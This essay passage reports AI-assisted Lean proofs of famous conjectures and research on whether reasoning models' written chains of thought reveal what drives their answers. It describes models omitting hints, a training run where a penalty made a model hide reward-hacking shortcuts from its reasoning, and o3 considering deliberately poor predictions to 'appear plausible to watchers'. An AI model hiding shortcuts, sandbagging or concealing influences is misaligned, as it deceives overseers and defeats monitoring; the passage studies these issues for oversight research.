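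Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of the note that Alpöge posted with the proof. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then went well beyond that. For example, the proof needs a long chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over primes up to X.

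Alpöge writes that he and Claude "also formalized the arguments", which suggests that formalisation was a separate task from finding them. They also had a prose draft. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, repeats Alpöge's statement that the draft ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later called that figure a joke, and Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at about 60,000 pages. Alpöge released only the Lean version because the prose was unreadable. None of this settles whether Claude was working in prose, in Lean or in both when it found the decisive steps.

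The order is clearer for two other results from 2026. In August, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster obtained a proof, written by a language model, that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can break down under a smooth force. The proof was very hard to read, and they verified it in Lean a week later. Claude also found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Anthropic reports that Claude had other agents review the proofs, look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. Claude then wrote a paper, and the result was formalised while two mathematicians were examining its work. In both cases Lean confirmed an existing argument, though it may also have been used earlier.

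### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody has read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which fills 175,187 files. Eight days before its release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release:

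- *Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?* Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted it.
- *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
- *Does it prove that statement?* Two independent tools confirmed that it does. Without this check, a library could define its own "zeta function" that always equals 1. Such a function has no zeros, so the hypothesis would be true of it for no interesting reason.
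- *Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?* Several separately written checkers accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that set theory is consistent.

Programs can answer the last three questions, but the first needs people. The statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, is short enough for them to read. With slightly simplified punctuation, it is:

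```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 → (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In English, the statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is ½. A reader has to think about each condition. Without the one about even numbers, the statement would be false, because the function is zero at −2. The condition about 1 is there because Lean requires a function to have a value at every input, so Mathlib gives the zeta function a value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. The reader also has to check the definition of `riemannZeta`.

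David Loeffler and Michael Stoll described their work on that definition and the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The statement was public before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit one.

The wording matters just as much for Navier–Stokes, where a formal statement has to specify that the outside force is smooth. Mathematicians had already produced similar breakdowns in related equations with rough forces, so omitting this condition could make the problem much easier.

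*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A checker written independently of Lean's kernel accepted all 1.48 million definitions and results that the theorems use.

A prose proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the day of Alpöge's release. Alessandro Masullo had written a 940-page draft without AI, and a colleague posted it earlier than planned. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within about eight hours. Models can therefore be very useful for checking prose, since a mathematician can confirm a fault once a model has pointed it out. But a check that found no faults would not have made the draft as certain as the Lean proof.

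### Proofs that nobody understands yet

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same five theorems, and Rubinstein confirmed that all six checkers in the standard test accept it. An advantage of formal proof is that Lean can check the new version without anyone comparing it with the old one, whereas a prose paper cut that drastically would need referees to read it again.

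It also suggests that the length of a formal proof is a poor measure of how much mathematics it contains. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an earlier project in which Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Part of the expansion is unavoidable, because a paper can cite earlier theorems, while Lean needs a formal proof of each one.

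A shorter proof can still be hard to follow. Alpöge admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from three AI systems, but it relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

How much a proof explains depends on more than whether it is formal. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Tao (2026) ranked three results from November 20 by how well people had digested them. All three have Lean proofs. The first, about the Euler equations, also has a paper that people can read. The second, a stronger Navier–Stokes result that needs no outside force, has a paper with a clear strategy, but the paper still needs to be written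 up properly. Tao ranked the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis last.

This affects how valuable the proof is, though some mathematicians may regard it as a matter of taste. Shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) pointed out that engineers and weather forecasters would gain little from knowing whether the Navier–Stokes equations can break down, since they already know from experience how well their simulations work. The problem was valuable largely because solving it should lead to ideas for further advances. Tao feared that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of such ideas. A Lean certificate does not prevent this, but it does give people a reliable proof to study, and they can ask a model to explain any line.

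### Why other fields are harder

Lean verified a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, not about real fluids. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so, as OpenAI notes, a breakdown marks a point where the equations no longer describe the fluid. Physicists need measurements to learn when that happens in practice.

Mathematicians can usually set such questions aside, because nearly all of them accept the same axioms and agree on what counts as a proof. In medicine or law, people often disagree about the premises. A programmer could write "this dose is safe for adults" or "the driver took reasonable care" as an axiom, and Lean would correctly derive the consequences. But rewarding a model for proofs that Lean accepts wouldn't teach it when to drop a premise, as it should when Alex's badge doesn't open the door.

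Some work outside mathematics does have exact rules. For instance, Lean can check a proof that a sorting program puts every possible list in order, and a model could learn from rewards for passing such checks, as AlphaProof did. The weak point is again the statement of what must be proved. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass.

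DeepSeek's method needs no axioms, so in principle it could also work for medical or legal arguments. It does need experts who agree about which arguments are good. Mathematicians can usually settle whether a proof has a gap by talking it through. But if two doctors grade the same argument differently and neither can persuade the other, a checker trained on their grades will learn something like the average of their opinions.

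Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that this kind of skill doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that a model could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The prose results from 2025 are mildly encouraging, because the models that earned gold-level scores were general language models rather than dedicated provers. But they earned those scores on problems whose solutions graders could judge right or wrong.

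## Reasoning text in deployed models

Most of the reasoning that commercial models write is never checked, whereas Olympiad coordinators read the prose proofs and Lean checks every line of a formal one. During training, developers reward the answers, so the reasoning can take any form that leads to them. Researchers have studied how this training changes the reasoning text and whether the text includes the factors that influenced the answer.

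### DeepSeek-R1's language reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek skipped the usual imitation stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could find. The reward depended only on the answer and the format. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning traces grew much longer.

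R1-Zero also began to write "wait" far more often, and it interrupted one algebra problem with "That's an aha moment I can flag here." The reward did not require this style or favor keeping to one language. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages in its base model's training data, in a single trace.

For the second model, R1, DeepSeek first had the model imitate thousands of readable, conversational traces. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that some of these came from R1-Zero and that human annotators had corrected them. DeepSeek then added a term to the reward:

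language reward = words in the target language / all words

Scoring attempts against one another can magnify this small bonus. Suppose all 16 attempts at a problem are right. Eight are in pure English and get a language reward of 1, while the other eight contain 5% Chinese words and get 0.95. After the usual scaling, the pure attempts score +1 and the mixed ones −1. These are the same scores that right and wrong attempts would get if half the answers were right and language played no part. When some answers are wrong, the reward for the answer matters much more than the language reward.

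DeepSeek measured how the language reward affected accuracy by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the traces increasingly mixed languages as training went on. With it, this model was about as accurate in mathematics and slightly less accurate in coding. The reward only counts words in the target language, so an incoherent trace written entirely in English would still earn the maximum reward when English is the target.

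Mixing languages can serve a purpose. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) reports that models often switch to quote the question or to translate part of it into a language they handle better. Performance on reasoning tasks tended to be better when the switching was accurate and worse when it came in bursts. The bursts may not cause the worse performance, since a hard question could lead to both.

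### Shorthand, "marinade" and other oddities

A bilingual reader can usually follow reasoning that mixes languages. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of English ones, and they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

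Shorthand is another common oddity. In long traces, DeepSeek-V3.2 drops verbs and spaces, and in puzzles with animal names it may write "Dg" for "Dog". This shorthand can use more tokens than full words, even though the model's training penalized length. "Dog" is one token and "Dg" is two, and one passage of shorthand took 92 tokens where full words would have taken 89. DeepSeek-V3.2 also sometimes writes a Chinese character that makes no sense but sounds like the right one, as people do when they type quickly on a phonetic keyboard. It probably learned both habits from people's hasty notes.

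The strangest text comes from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The meaning of some passages is easy enough to guess. In a sample from Apollo Research, the model writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation" while reasoning about whether anyone will notice a broken rule. Other passages seem to mean nothing. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes one that runs "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats some of these words more than ten times. On science questions, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do in ordinary text.

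1a3orn lists six possible causes, which may overlap, and suggests how to tell them apart:

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The words form a more efficient language | Removing them lowers accuracy a lot |
| They are a useless habit that happened to accompany good answers | Removing them changes little |
| They help the model break out of a repetitive line of thought | They come in long blocks, and removing them does some harm |
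| The model is hiding its reasoning | They are more common when someone may be watching |
| The language drifts at random | Penalizing strange text costs nothing |
| Habits learned on different problems conflict | They appear mostly on unusual questions |

The limited evidence counts against the explanation that models are hiding their reasoning. In alignment tests, where a model has most reason to expect a reader, o3 used "marinade" less often than on the science questions, though still 6,943 times as often as people do. DeepSeek's small loss in coding counts slightly against purely random drift.

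The useless-habit explanation fits how the training works, since a reward for the right answer also reinforces any nonsense in the same attempt. Meta's researchers saw this when they trained CWM, a coding model. Gibberish became rarer at first, because it usually led to wrong answers, but it could increase later, after some attempts that contained it had succeeded. There is also some support for the idea that nonsense helps a model leave an unproductive line of reasoning. After one long run of repeated words, o3 wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then returned to the question.

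### Is readable English the default?

In 2026 people who study these traces argued about what would happen if developers rewarded only right answers and left the text alone.

One side expects the meanings of words to drift. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read until DeepSeek intervened, and words in o3's reasoning had taken on new meanings even before its safety training. That training seems to have added most of the endless repetition in o3's reasoning. On this view, Anthropic's Claude models write readable English because their training pushed them to. Anthropic trained directly on its models' reasoning text until Claude 4.5, and with several recent models it accidentally exposed the reasoning to the grader in some training episodes. Those who expect drift predict something like a person's private notes, which the writer can use but other people can't follow, rather than an alien language.

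The other side thinks that rewarding right answers does little to determine the style of the reasoning, which depends more on the text the model starts from and on details of the training. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, Kimi and many other models write something close to ordinary English, and some of them are more capable than o3, which makes o3 the exception. This side also objects that the drift theory is hard to refute, because its supporters can count unreadable reasoning as drift and explain readable reasoning as the result of training for readability. The objection has some force, because most companies don't disclose how they treat the reasoning text.

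Before reinforcement learning, developers often train a new model on an older one's reasoning traces, and the new model can inherit their style. This may be why GPT-5 uses some of o3's odd words, and why Claude's reasoning stayed readable after Anthropic stopped rewarding the text directly. Deployed models are therefore poor evidence for either side of the argument, because we rarely know what reasoning text they were first trained on.

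DeepSeek's experiment with the 7-billion-parameter model is better evidence, since the two runs differed only in the language reward. It supports the first side only on language mixing, which is easier to measure than a change in what "vantage" means. Other evidence suggests that efforts to keep text readable don't always work. OpenAI's safety training trained o3's reasoning directly by imitation and apparently made it less readable. In Arun Jose's ratings of how illegible models' traces are, R1-Zero scored 4.59 and R1 scored 4.30, a small difference given how much DeepSeek did to make R1 readable. But regular users of R1 find its reasoning easy to read, and some have tried and failed to reproduce Jose's results.

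A developer could settle this by starting several copies of a model from the same readable text, rewarding only their answers, and publishing their traces throughout training. Until someone does, it seems safest to assume that reasoning won't stay readable by itself and that keeping it in one language has little downside.

### Hints that models don't mention

Readable reasoning can still leave out what determined the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint.

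Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it just to be brief. In another experiment, reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for rewards, and they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the main test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that changed their answers. Type of training predicted this rate better than model size did. The models mentioned hints about their own earlier answers least often (35.5%), then hints about somebody's opinion (53.9%). *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How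 Preference Cues* (2026) adds that the way a hint reaches the model also matters.

The results depend heavily on who or what judges the traces, so the higher rates don't show that models became more honest between 2025 and 2026. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints about somebody's opinion, agreement between two of the methods was as low as 0.06, barely better than chance.

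By another of Young's measures, a keyword search, about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers that users see did. Young takes this as a sign that models recognize the influence and then suppress it. But the keywords listed in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) include "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily turn up by chance in a long trace. Answers also leave things out because they are summaries. Even so, anyone who reads only the answer will miss most of these hints.

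A model can copy a professor's answer from a hint without writing anything down, because copying takes no calculation. It can't solve a long version of the bookshelf problem that way, so the low rates at which models mention hints don't mean that they can also keep long calculations out of their reasoning text.

Models can do more unwritten work than the early experiments with dots suggested. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave commercial models filler tokens without training the models to use them. On one of two tasks, filler raised accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The gain for Opus 4.6 may be exaggerated because the researchers couldn't insert the filler directly into its response.

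Readers also have trouble seeing which written steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step affected a model's chance of success, then tested whether the text alone reveals the important steps. The text reveals them fairly well when the answer is wrong, but hardly at all when the answer is right.

### Google's misplaced penalty

If models don't always mention what they are doing, developers may be tempted to train the reasoning text itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes what happened when Google did this by accident. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that only works on the tests.

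*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any released model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and didn't mention 11 of them. If shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, it took 126 at the end and didn't mention 46. The unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone who judged by the reasoning text alone would have thought the problem had shrunk by about a tenth, when it had grown by about a quarter.

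In a similar run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the incident to explain why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

DeepSeek's language reward also acts on the text, but it doesn't depend on whether a trace discloses a shortcut, so it doesn't directly train the model to omit the disclosure. A reward for reasoning that sounds honest would be riskier. Some models may also be better than others at controlling what they write. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, a test of how well a model controls its reasoning text on request, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet.

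### What a formal medium would change

Even in formal logic, a model could write a valid derivation after finding the answer another way. Suppose the Alex puzzle comes with a note that a professor thinks Alex has access. A model could take its answer from the note and then write the six-line proof. The checker would accept the proof, which wouldn't mention the professor.

The checker would be more useful if the professor were wrong. No valid proof leads from the premises of that puzzle to "Alex does not have access", so a model that followed the professor would have to include a faulty step or change a premise. A program can detect both if somebody has supplied the premises as formulas. Formal reasoning can therefore limit the damage from a bad hint, even though it doesn't reveal the hint. This protection is weaker for most questions in the hint studies, because they depend on facts that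 the question doesn't state, and a model could add a false fact as a premise and reason validly from it.

Young describes a stricter method, Faithful CoT, in which the model turns the question into a program and a computer runs it to get the answer. The written text does produce the answer here, but it doesn't show why the model wrote that program and not another. If a note from the professor led the model to leave out the rule about engineers, the program would run correctly but give the wrong answer.

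Models also might not keep writing valid steps. When one maze model was rewarded for right answers, valid traces became rarer among its correct solutions. Rewarding the steps themselves, as PROOF-R1 does, would counter this. It would also put training pressure on the text, as Google's penalty did, but a model can't pass the check by leaving out a step the proof needs. It could still leave out anything that isn't part of the proof.

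A formal derivation would be easier to check than ordinary reasoning text, but it would not record the model's intentions, which may be what a human monitor most wants to know. In one test, o3 considered giving poor predictions on purpose and wrote in its reasoning, "But we also want to appear plausible to watchers". Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued in 2025 that reasoning text can help people catch misbehavior even if it isn't a complete record of how the model reached its answer.

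### Could reasoning without words be safer?

Some people argue that models should give up readable reasoning for the sake of alignment. Their argument concerns tasks that no program can grade exactly, such as inventing a joke. To train written reasoning for this task, developers usually need a reward model that estimates how funny people will find each joke, and the model being trained can learn to write jokes that the reward model overrates.

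If a model reasons in internal states, as Coconut does, developers may not need a reward model. Choosing a written token is an all-or-nothing step, so training can't calculate how a slightly different choice would have changed the result. Internal states are continuous numbers, so training can work backwards through them and adjust each one to make a target output, such as a good joke written by a person, more probable. The model would learn by imitation instead of from a grader that it could learn to fool.

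Developers can get a similar effect with written reasoning by rewarding each trace according to how probable it makes the human-written joke, though the model would probably need more examples or more computing power. The method also works badly when there are many good answers, because a model that thought of an excellent joke would get no credit if the training example contained a different one. Matching good answers in training doesn't show that the model will behave well in other situations, where people would want to read its reasoning.

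If models reasoned in internal states instead of words, people would lose even the partial view of reasoning they have now, which already falls short of what MIRI hoped for from its Visible Thoughts Project. Even after the damage done by Google's accidentally misplaced penalty, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts in plain words. If it had reasoned in internal states, people would have needed other tools to find any of them.
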